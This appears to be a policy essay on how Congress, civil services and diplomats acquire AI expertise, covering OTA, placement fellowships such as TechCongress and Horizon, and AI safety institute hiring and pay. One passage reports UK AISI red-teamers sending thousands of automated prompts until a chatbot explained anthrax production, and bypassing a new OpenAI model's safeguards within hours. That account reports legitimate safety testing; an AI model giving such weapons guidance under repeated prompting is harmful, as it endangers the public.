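Congress used to employ staff whose only job was to help it understand technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, when Newt Gingrich, the speaker of the House, was pushing for smaller government. OTA produced about 750 reports. Committee leaders requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them.

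OTA also gave quicker advice, and its staff could work closely with committees. During debates over the Clean Air Act, they modelled the likely effects of different provisions for the House and Senate committees writing the law. Max Moran, who wants Congress to rebuild the office, mentions in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that it also studied the accuracy of polygraph tests. That problem is much like deciding whether a benchmark measures what a company says it measures.

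The Brennan Center argues that Congress makes expensive mistakes without technical help. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built to detect people crossing the border. In 2007 testimony, Boeing promised "proven technology", but nobody had tested the system adequately, and it did not work properly. Signs of trouble were already evident that year, yet apparently no one raised them during congressional oversight. A technically fluent aide would have asked where the technology had worked before and whether conditions there were similar to those in the desert.

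The story is weaker evidence for OTA than it looks, because Congress still had the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers questions from members and committees. Either could have looked into Boeing's claim. An office of experts helps only if somebody suspects a problem and asks about it.

GAO had also lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and CRS more than 27%. GAO has since rebuilt part of what Congress lost. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, and in its first few years it produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who used to work at CRS, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

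In October 2026 five House members, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Individual legislators could ask the new office for help without its board's approval, and it would have to reply within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. It could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutions for up to a year. Supporters had tried and failed to revive OTA in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

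One objection is cost. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The new bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. That would pay for a small office at best, which would have trouble answering every legislator within two weeks.

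A new office might also repeat what GAO and CRS already do, which the bill tries to prevent by making it coordinate with them. Speed is less of a problem, because such an office can work quickly for a legislature, even if it is slow by the standards of AI research. Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, which produced a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

Being able to talk to experts matters more for aides' fluency than which office employs those experts. CRS no longer lends its specialists to committees, though the House Appropriations Committee has looked into restoring the practice. A specialist who sits with the committee staff can read a company's letter with them and explain why one paragraph bothers her. Over a few months, they would start to notice such paragraphs themselves. A report that arrives two weeks after they request it can answer their question, but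 it gives them much less practice at spotting problems.

The Brennan Center proposes a hub inside GAO that would introduce legislators to outside experts and keep panels of them available for as long as a policy debate lasts. The hub would cost less than a new agency and give staff the repeated contact they need. It would have to choose its experts carefully, since many people who know how to test models have worked for the companies that make them. But congressional staff tend to trust their own support agencies. In one study the Brennan Center cites, even the most ideological staff trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

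### Asking a chatbot

Aides who have no expert to call can ask a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff use AI to prepare questions for hearings and to draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna copied a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Luna wrote that this was "not a shocker" and that "most staff use it."

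CRS has tested AI on a much simpler job, summarising bills. Over two years it tried six models on about 1,000 bills. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met...*, the CRS director told a House committee that fewer than 3% of the results met the agency's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

Many of the 97% of summaries that CRS rejected could still have helped an aide who only wanted a rough idea of a bill. CRS needs a stricter standard because it publishes its summaries for the whole of Congress. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, has said that it cannot risk a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson complained in her testimony that no AI system can meet such a standard, though a junior analyst's first draft might fail it too. Some of the models that CRS tested must also be out of date by now.

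But an aide can check a chatbot's summary against the bill. If she asks it what is wrong with a company's safety test, she can't check the answer unless she already understands such tests. So the CRS trial may make chatbots seem less suitable for ordinary office work than they are, while understating the risk of relying on them for technical advice.

Chatbots are probably better at suggesting questions. Suppose a company claims its new model refuses dangerous requests, and an aide wants a question for her senator to ask at a hearing. A chatbot might well suggest asking how many requests the testers tried. The witness says 10,000, which sounds like a lot, so the senator moves on. A fluent aide would want to know whether the testers had tried to trick the model or had just made the same sort of request 10,000 times.

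The aide can prepare for this by having the chatbot play the witness and practising her follow-ups. This would be worth an hour, especially if someone who runs evaluations reviews the results. On her own, she might not notice the chatbot's bad answers, and she could go into the hearing more confident but no better informed. She may also be using a product of the company she wants to question. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reports that the three chat tools Senate staff can use free of charge come from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

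NPR also found that the Senate had not authorised agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, though many of its current debates are about them. The Senate's security officials are cautious because an agent with access to a computer's files can carry out a long task by itself. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, agreed that tools which might send data elsewhere are a significant risk, but thought the way the Senate works was a bigger reason for the delay.

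The restriction can give aides a false idea of what models do. A chat window is a fairly limited kind of harness. Aides who have seen a model only in that setting may find it hard to believe that the same model could break into another company's computers, and even harder to ask sensible questions about how it happened. The Senate could let aides watch an agent work on a computer that holds no Senate data, ideally with someone who can explain its mistakes.

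### Whom civil servants learn from

Government departments had similar problems long before they worked on AI. A British committee under Lord Fulton found in 1968 that civil servants often had to give advice on subjects they did not understand well enough. It recommended that they spend their careers in one broad area, either economic or social policy, partly so that they could work better with specialists. When an official moves from AI to pensions after two years, her successor has to learn from scratch which researchers to believe.

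In *Knowledge and Knowing in Policy Work* (2013), Jo Maybin studied how civil servants in England's Department of Health learn in practice. Earlier research had suggested that published evidence played only a small part in British health policy, and she wanted to know what officials used instead. In 2010 and 2011 she spent 60 hours interviewing officials and observing their meetings. Most of the officials were mid-ranking and worked on prominent policies.

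Maybin devotes a chapter to learning through interaction and remarks that many of the people she studied, like her, think best in conversation. This fits what Collins found among physicists, except that Collins learned from people who did the physics. Two officials who discuss hospital waiting times or a system card may help each other think without either of them knowing how a hospital or an AI model works.

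Her method may also have made conversation look more important than it is. She relied on interviews and meetings, and would have seen little of any research papers officials read alone in the evening. Sixty hours in one department is enough to show that conversation matters to these officials, but not how much of their knowledge comes from it.

She also found, more worryingly for AI policy, that officials' sense of themselves as professionals depended most on knowing how to make policy. They also used facts, figures and stories to win support for policies and defend decisions already made. These are proper parts of the job, but an official can become very good at them without learning much about the subject, and colleagues may still regard her as the department's expert. If the official works on AI, colleagues will start to bring her their technical questions, and she may be reluctant to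 admit that she cannot answer them.

Britain's Civil Service Code tells officials to take "due account" of expert advice, but this gives them little help when two experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Officials still have to decide how much weight each expert deserves, and for that they need to know something about the experts' standing with other specialists.

### Why diplomats have it harder

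Diplomats also learn by talking, but some of the people they talk to are trying to mislead them. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that states may misrepresent both what they want and what they are doing. A negotiator who exaggerates what her country's AI models can do doesn't want to be found out, unlike the physicists Collins talked to, who would usually have been glad for him to discover that they were wrong about a detector.

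Even honest experts may be unable to tell a diplomat much. Governments keep quiet about how they use AI in security and intelligence work, and companies have commercial reasons to hide their models' failures. If a diplomat has to explain to an ally why the United States limits chip sales, for example, the most persuasive evidence may be secret. She needs to know enough to judge the public evidence, and to recognise when a colleague is using secrecy to avoid a difficult question.

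Diplomats also use AI in their own work, where it is harder to learn from mistakes than in an aide's. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarise a bill can find its errors the same afternoon. A diplomat who uses a model to predict how another government will respond to an offer may wait months for the talks to end. If they fail, she will not know whether the prediction was wrong, the offer was poor or the other side had an election coming.

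So far, diplomats have little published research to help them find out, for example, how well a model analyses a negotiation. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of academic work from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Their search would have missed anything secret, and may have missed relevant papers whose abstracts don't mention foreign policy.

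They suggest dividing diplomatic work into smaller, testable tasks and having humans combine the results. A ministry could try this with old negotiations whose outcomes it knows. It might test whether a model can find every concession in a set of past statements, and have experienced negotiators check the answers. The ministry would have to watch for models whose training data included the outcome. Diplomats who helped design the test would learn about evaluations from the people who ran it, while working on a subject they know better than any engineer does.

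Small countries probably need technical advice most. An official who handles every technology negotiation for a small foreign ministry covers as many subjects as a congressional aide, and may have no equivalent of the Congressional Research Service to call. A few such ministries could share a technical adviser and speak with her regularly, so each would at least have someone to ask before the next round of talks.

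## How placement fellowships work

Placement fellowships select people with technical backgrounds to work for a year in legislative offices, government agencies and sometimes think tanks, usually at a nonprofit's expense. This gives an office someone technical to talk to every day. TechCongress, one of the best known, works only with Congress. It placed 15 people there in 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015, according to its programme manager, Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 to come that year.

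Travis Moore started TechCongress after six years as a congressional aide, because he kept getting questions about technology and could find few experts to ask. He copied a programme that brings health professionals to Congress for a year. People in Washington liked the idea, but most of those he spoke to in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

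### Who gets in

TechCongress asks applicants for essays and a policy memo, interviews them in several rounds and checks their references. In its first few years it looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since accepted journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and for 2026 it also invited specialists in climate, space, criminal justice and online public services. It hoped to recruit 20 people that year, and 16 arrived. For 2027, Khan writes, it is concentrating on energy and climate, government innovation, and how science is funded and carried out.

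Legislators need help with all of these subjects, so the wider definition makes sense for Congress. It also means an office with a TechCongress fellow may still have nobody who understands machine learning.

Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, but it doesn't require a degree in either. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. They can show their expertise through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or "deep self-study", according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice set the same terms a year earlier. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers.

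Charlie Mlcek, for example, a 2025 economics graduate featured in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, went straight from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon AI policy fellow. He had written his final project on the implications of advanced AI, and says that econometrics made him confident about assessing evidence. That training could help him spot a weak comparison in a system card, but he would still need evaluators to tell him which tests to distrust, as would a physicist new to the field.

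Horizon has good reason to accept self-study, since someone who has spent two years teaching herself to run evaluations may know more about current models than a computer scientist who graduated in 2015. But to distinguish her from an applicant who has only read a lot, Horizon's work test must include technical questions, and someone who runs evaluations must mark the answers.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) draws more heavily on research scientists. For 2025–26 it chose six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates (Wood, 2025). One was Guenevere Chen, an associate professor of electrical engineering in Texas, who took a one-year appointment to work on AI and health.

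The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration, Transformer reports. Unlike a placement fellowship, it doesn't add staff to an office, but its participants still have their government jobs when the course ends.

### Orientation and matching

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks learning about Congress. In January 2026, the first week covered committees, the organisations that try to influence them and how a bill becomes law. The second week covered memos, letters and hearings, and former fellows described their work on algorithmic accountability and data privacy. At the end of the month, the fellows met congressional staff at a reception, and they interviewed with offices over the next two months.

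Horizon's training is part-time and mostly remote, so participants can keep their jobs. It runs from January to March, focuses on how government works and how to write for it, and ends with a weekend in Washington. Participants then spend April and May looking for a host.

Both courses teach government to people who are supposed to know the technology already. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained why in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). When he recruited for a think tank, he often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to take a chance on technical people with no policy experience. He thought government was losing good technical people this way. Ten weeks on memos and agencies is right for an engineer, but a historian who has read about AI in her spare time probably needs to spend them with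 people who test models.

The fellow and the office then choose each other. A TechCongress fellow reports to a senior member of the office's staff, such as the legislative director, and does much the same work as other aides, according to a TechCongress job advertisement (2026). Horizon says that nearly all its fellows find a host and that most get more than one offer. The placement can still surprise a fellow. Victoria Houed, who wanted to work on consumer protection, told Roll Call that TechCongress placed her with the Speaker of the House.

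Offices look for more than technical knowledge. In 2018 TechCongress commissioned an evaluation of its first three classes. For that evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. In seven of the ten cases, interviewees said the office had taken a fellow because of the legislator's committee assignments. One supervisor used interviews to see whether candidates picked up on social cues.

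That supervisor was probably right about what makes a good colleague. But if an office wants a fellow because nobody there understands machine learning, its staff can hardly judge in an interview whether a candidate does, so they have to trust the programme's selection.

### Pay and the law

Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, while the host organisation directs and supervises their work. For 2027 Horizon offers $130,000 to most fellows, $78,000 to junior ones and at least $190,000 to senior ones, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 it offered $105,000 to most fellows and $70,000 to junior ones. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want to pay enough to attract people who would later refuse a government salary.

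Horizon's newer scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, pays considerably more. Horizon announced it in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* to fill an "urgent shortage" of staff in federal offices. It offers $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior people, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026). Another one-year scheme, for AI safety posts in federal agencies, offered $190,000, according to *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a notice circulated by the professional network WISP.

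Higher pay makes sense if an agency needs an experienced evaluator next month and is content to lose her in a year. It may work less well for Horizon's original aim of starting long government careers, for the reason Zwetsloot gave. The Rapid Response scheme also accepts self-study, but asks for work experience too.

House and Senate rules allow offices to host fellows whom an outside programme pays. Federal agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, and the two organisations can agree to extend the loan for up to two more. A written agreement sets out whether the agency pays all, part or none of the person's salary. The National Science Foundation has long used the law to bring in academics to run its grant programmes.

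The main attraction for a machine-learning professor is that she can keep her university job. She could spend two years in the Department of Commerce and then return to her laboratory, where she would catch up on the research and could advise her successor at the department. But the law is poorly suited to someone who has just left an AI company, because companies cannot lend staff under it and a person must normally have worked for the lending institution for at least 90 days. It also does not cover the offices of members of Congress, which is one reason programmes such as TechCongress matter more there.

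The federal government also has a recruitment scheme, Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for two years. Its first group was meant to have about 1,000 people, roughly seven times as many as TechCongress has ever placed. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios touts ‘incredible’ interest in Tech Force* lists OpenAI, Meta and xAI among the companies taking part, and the White House's science director said that companies had agreed to let some employees "do a tour in the government". Former officials were less impressed, because the administration had dismissed many of the government's technologists the year before. People also disagree about whether fellows are influenced by their funders or former employers.

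### How many have done machine-learning research?

TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* contains short biographies of the 16 fellows who arrived that month. Readers can use these biographies to estimate how many had done machine-learning research before they joined.

A person counts as a researcher here only if their biography describes research in which they developed or studied learning methods, or trained or tested models. Using an existing model in a product or managing a company's AI policy isn't enough. A person counts as a possible researcher if their biography doesn't describe such research but mentions work that often involves it, or a current doctorate that may.

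| What the biography describes | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | None |
| Possible machine-learning research | Indri Adisoemarta, Alexander Koch, La Chiara Landrum, Chris Pisani |
| Other work on AI | Katherine Jin, Kent Keil, Nate Owens, Yalini Prabhakaran, Evan Straka |
| Other technical or policy work | Stephen Duraiswamy, Hope Mango, Matthew McMillan, Elizabeth Merrigan, Rae Moar, Daniel Reichert, Jeremy Yu |

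Koch comes closest. He has experience in machine learning, built news-analysis tools using language models and worked on detecting an irregular heartbeat. Pisani is a doctoral candidate in computer science whose specialities include AI, and the other two possible researchers are data scientists. A biography of about 50 words can easily leave out a research project, so some or all of these four may belong in the first row.

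TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the work of the 15 fellows who found offices (Pisani is not on the list). Nine of them work on AI, but none of those nine is among the possible researchers. Koch works on export controls and semiconductors, Adisoemarta on energy, the environment and technology policy, and Landrum on making the House Appropriations Committee run better.

Fellows can be useful on AI without having done machine-learning research. Moar, who works on AI oversight for House Democrats, built software at Google that other engineers used to run tests. A harness does a similar job, so she would probably be quick to suspect a broken one. Merrigan led a team at Facebook that reduced the spread of content unsuitable for teenagers, so she knows from experience how a company decides what to count when it measures harm from its own product.

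They might still miss problems peculiar to machine learning, such as contaminated tests, unless they have talked a lot with evaluators, and short biographies don't show whether they have. One fellow in Shorr's study worried about "overconfidence in a domain area I actually don't have expertise in". He had disagreed with two other fellows on a subject he knew well, and this made him more careful about subjects he didn't.

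Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes Horizon's fellows in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* as "experts with outstanding scientific expertise." Some fellows surely have such expertise, but the fellowship doesn't require it. An aide who wants help with a system card should ask the new AI fellow what she has worked on and which evaluators she knows.

### What the fellow learns

Fellows pick up legislative work much as Collins picked up gravitational-wave physics, by spending their days among people who talk about it. One told Shorr that 95% of the learning was "just showing up", and that at first he probably made more work for his colleagues than he saved them. Another assumed that people who sat in meetings all day were only pretending to work, but later decided they were collecting different views and thinking a problem through together before advising someone powerful. A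 supervisor said newcomers eventually begin to understand the half-sentences that staff use with each other.

Most of this knowledge is unwritten. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft to become a fellow in 2022, expected documents and a plan for her first 90 days. She found that colleagues passed on what they knew by word of mouth and some of it got lost. Houed found that a person's committee, seniority and place in the leadership mattered more than whether they had good ideas.

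Shorr found that fellows could take on significant responsibilities within two months. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another filled in for a colleague who had left.

Of the ten fellows, seven worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings with visitors to the office. Only two worked on bills, which take longer and are harder to write. Fellows and supervisors thought technologists were especially well suited to the meetings, because fellows could act as what Shorr calls "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors".

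Suppose a lobbyist tells an office that her company could not shut down an AI model once thousands of businesses depend on it. A fellow who has run a large online service would ask what the company does when it has to withdraw a faulty update. Even if he has never trained a model, he knows that large services usually plan for such withdrawals.

One fellow disagreed with this emphasis on technical skill. He told Shorr he had succeeded because he was "an activist more than a technologist", and he thought that breaking a problem into practical steps mattered more than deep knowledge of engineering. He may be right about what gets a bill passed, but if so, an office could be delighted with a fellow whose technical judgement nobody had tested.

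### What the office learns

Supervisors praised their fellows. One said that having a fellow was like switching from ordinary television to high definition, and another said that the fellow "just made us so much faster". These comments describe the benefit of having an expert in the office, but they don't show that the other staff learned anything they could use without the fellow.

Shorr asked fellows whether their colleagues had come to understand technology better, but he reports far more about what the fellows did. Colleagues can be expected to learn less from a fellow than she learns from them, because she hears legislative staff talk all day, while each of them may hear her talk about technology for a few minutes a week. Blind people pass as sighted much more easily than the reverse, probably because they too hear far more of the other group's talk.

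The office hears from only one specialist and picks up her opinions about which researchers and companies to believe. If she has a low opinion of a group of evaluators, her colleagues probably will too. Her knowledge of models also fades while she is busy with hearings.

An office could get more from a fellow's year there if the fellow's colleagues did some of the questioning. Before a company visits, the fellow could go through its claims with an aide who will still be there in two years, let the aide lead the meeting, and afterwards point out which answers the aide should have pursued. The meeting might go a little worse, but the aide would be able to handle the next one.

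### When the fellow leaves

An office is most likely to keep a fellow's knowledge if it hires her. By the end of 2025, 35 of about 130 TechCongress fellows (27%) had become congressional staff, including five from that year's class of 14, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Connor Sandagata, for instance, stayed in Congress as an adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis and, like other aides, has several subjects to keep up with: AI, technology, innovation, export controls and permits for data centres.

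Fellowships can also lead to new institutions. Congress created the House Digital Service as a result of a one-time digital services fellowship that TechCongress ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*, from Georgetown's McCourt School. Fellows also helped build systems for electronic bill submission and digital signatures. These projects have made Congress work better, but they don't help aides question AI companies.

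When a fellow leaves without a replacement, the office still has her memos and phone number. Calling her may be more useful than consulting the memos, because she can answer questions about newer models.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students, usually for about three months, and many of them write a short briefing that the office publishes for MPs and peers. Three months is too short for a student to learn much about Parliament. But the students work beside permanent science advisers, who can correct the briefing and are still there when a legislator asks about it, so less knowledge is lost when the students return to their doctorates.

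The US Congress has fewer permanent experts to learn from fellows. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026), who was a TechCongress fellow in 2020, points out that committees employ just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. She complains that many investigations now consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing made for social media, where they used to involve interviews, documents and a long report. The fellows in Shorr's study also worked most on letters and hearings, so a fellow who joins a short-staffed office may simply help it produce more of them.

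She wants Congress to rebuild its permanent staff. Zwetsloot, who runs a fellowship, agrees that such programmes are "not a long-term solution by themselves". Ten of the TechCongress fellows in 2026 work in members' personal offices, of which there are more than 500. A few members may recruit their own experts, as Irwin reports Moran is doing, but most will depend on experts recruited by others for a long time.

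### What the evaluations measured

Measuring what a fellow changes would require comparing offices that have one with similar offices that don't. The closest study is a randomised trial by Max Crowley and colleagues, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), which connected some congressional offices, but not others, with researchers on child and family policy. Afterwards, the connected offices placed more value on research for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The participating researchers also learned about policy.

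The participating offices were chosen at random, so the contact with researchers probably caused the difference. But that contact was much lighter than a year's placement, and the subject has a large body of published research, which claims about a new AI model usually lack. Aides can also use more research without judging it well, for example by quoting a company's flawed benchmark in a bill.

Shorr's interviews are better evidence of what fellows do day to day than of how much good they do. He heard from both sides of the placement in most cases, and people in different offices told him similar things. The interviews are weak evidence of how much good fellows do, because Shorr writes that he was not judging performance or looking for weaknesses as an evaluator normally would, and he put his suggestions for the programme in a separate confidential report. He interviewed only ten fellows,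 half of whom were still in their placements at the time, and all ten placements ended before today's AI models existed.

Programmes usually report how many fellows stay in public life, but they count different things. TechCongress says 27% of its fellows became congressional staff and two-thirds moved into public service or nonprofits. Horizon says over 90% of its former fellows took full-time jobs in policy and government. A think-tank job might count towards Horizon's figure but not towards TechCongress's 27%. The average congressional aide had served only about three years when researchers last surveyed them, so some of the 35 TechCongress fellows who became staff may have since left Congress.

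The figures also don't show how many of these people would have gone into policy anyway. Mlcek had already interned in Congress and wanted to return. Horizon selects people who are willing to work for a public salary, which is sensible, but it means a high figure partly reflects whom it chose. AAAS could learn more by tracking how many of the candidates who narrowly missed one of its six places ended up in government without its help.

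Founders Pledge adds little to this. It interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows and other people in policy, all of whom praised the programme's ability to find good placements. Every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but people who owe their job to a programme are likely to say so. Founders Pledge acknowledges that it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It wanted to help donors decide whether to give money, and a record of successful placements may be enough for that.

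None of this research tested whether fellows or their colleagues can tell a technology company's sound claims from its misleading ones. The closest evidence is an anecdote about the 2018 hearings in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress for about ten hours. A fellow who had helped to prepare one legislator told Shorr that most of the questioning was disappointing, and he thought other offices did badly because they had no technical staff. He was proud of how his own office had done. He may well have been right, but he was judging his own work, and an office that asks for a technology fellow probably already cares more about such a hearing.

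The programmes could run a fairer comparison cheaply. Since most Horizon fellows get several offers, some offices must lose a fellow they wanted to another office every year. Horizon could test how well aides in those offices and aides in the offices that got a fellow question a company briefing, once in the spring and again a year later. If the aides who had worked beside a fellow improved no more than the others, the offices would know that they had an expert on staff for a year but learned little from her.

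## How AI safety institutes recruit researchers and pass on what they find

AI safety institutes hire researchers who can build their own harness and rerun a company's test, whereas a placement fellow can ask the company which harness it used. The state employs these researchers directly, and they have the contributory expertise that most fellows lack.

The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four UK AISI researchers in a government building on Parliament Square in spring 2026, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. By asking good questions, a fellow might have learned how many prompts OpenAI had tried, but not what the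 untried ones would do.

Governments find it hard to hire AI safety researchers because AI companies pay more and make hiring decisions faster. Someone also has to explain an institute's test results to ministers and regulators who could not have run the tests themselves.

### Hiring without an open competition

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission oversees this rule and can grant exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. UK AISI asked for an exception in 2024 because it had to start work quickly and could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The researchers it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying.

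The Civil Service Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". According to its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), a department can use these to get approval for several exceptional appointments, under agreed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint. UK AISI could use them for a small number of people in certain types of role, and had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews. It reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it had met the conditions and later raised the number of exceptions it could make. The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

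The Civil Service Commission considered 442 exceptions across the whole civil service between January and November 2025, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). It publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior grade, or above. Junior researchers would normally fall below that grade, so outsiders cannot easily see how many of them joined UK AISI this way.

AI safety is a small field in which many researchers know each other, so an institute in a hurry could end up hiring its employees' friends. Technical interviews offer some protection, since a friend still has to answer the questions. UK AISI also advertises posts publicly. Its *Misuse Red Team* notice, which closed in September 2026, lists six possible stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders. Few candidates could complete all six in a week. The notice gives hands-on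 research with language models and a record of peer-reviewed papers as examples of useful experience, not as strict requirements.

UK AISI can judge candidates much better than a congressional office choosing a fellow can, because its interviewers do the job themselves. A new institute gets this advantage only after it has hired a few good researchers, so its first appointments are especially important. UK AISI's early leaders included people who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

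### What researchers earn

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* notice for its cyber team lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", and is outside the pay framework that normally covers government technologists. At the top level, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, almost half the total. The allowance makes the salary more competitive, but the employer's pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base.

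Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared what European public bodies, developers and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pay technical staff:

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in Europe | $241,000 to $422,000, with some posts above $724,000 |

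The company figures are rough because they come from self-reported salaries on websites. They also leave out shares, which would make the gap larger. UK AISI's advertised maximum of £145,000 is now about $193,000. That is a little above the figure in the table but still a fifth below the bottom of the companies' range. The Horizon fellowship offers senior fellows in the United States about the same amount.

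The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff, while The Indian Express puts its whole workforce at roughly 100. The two may have counted differently or at different times, but either figure makes it one of the largest groups of its kind in any government. It has £66m a year to spend and priority access to public supercomputers.

UK AISI also offers recruits things that money cannot easily buy, such as access to several companies' models before release and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who helps lead the red team, chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, which shows that some researchers will accept less money for this work. It would be more useful to know how many people turned UK AISI down, and whether they were better than those who accepted.

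### A smaller team in Washington

CAISI can hire faster than most American agencies because it has direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when they face a severe shortage of candidates. It can appoint anyone who meets the minimum qualifications, without ranking applicants or giving veterans their usual preference. The hiring notice for its Frontier Assessment team limits résumés to two pages. New staff would design evaluations of American and foreign models, run machine-learning experiments and brief officials.

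CAISI's minimum qualifications are fairly loose. An applicant needs a year of experience that shows a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, so a programmer who has never trained or tested a model could qualify. Degrees do not count. These rules let CAISI hire a self-taught evaluator whom stricter ones would exclude, but they also make the team's quality depend heavily on whoever makes the final choice.

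The terms may put off some good candidates, such as researchers with secure university posts. CAISI can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition. It may also require a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest.

CAISI also has little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed.

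If a researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 40 researchers, with nothing left for computing power or managers. With $100 million, it could employ 100 researchers and have $75 million left for everything else.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told the same House hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and that this would take money because companies pay them more. Short tours suit people who would never leave research permanently, but they work for CAISI only if its managers stay long enough to teach new arrivals how the tests work and what went wrong last time.

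CAISI lost two directors in 2026. It removed Collin Burns in April, within days of hiring him, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, MeriTalk reported. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then also became CAISI's acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left.

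### Europe's larger, less technical office

The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140. That is more people than CAISI could afford, but only some of them are technical. Gardhouse and colleagues include lawyers, economists, policy analysts and operations staff in the total. Some of the office's six units promote AI or work on using it for social good. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone.

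The AI Office hires under the European Commission's rules, which are slow and put pressure on managers to balance nationalities. It also competes for staff with EU countries that are building their own teams, such as Germany, whose draft law proposed 100 posts for its national authority. The AI Office's highest base pay, $109,000, is below the bottom of the range that Gardhouse and colleagues give for senior technical jobs at UK AISI, so a researcher who wants to work in government can earn much more in London than in Brussels.

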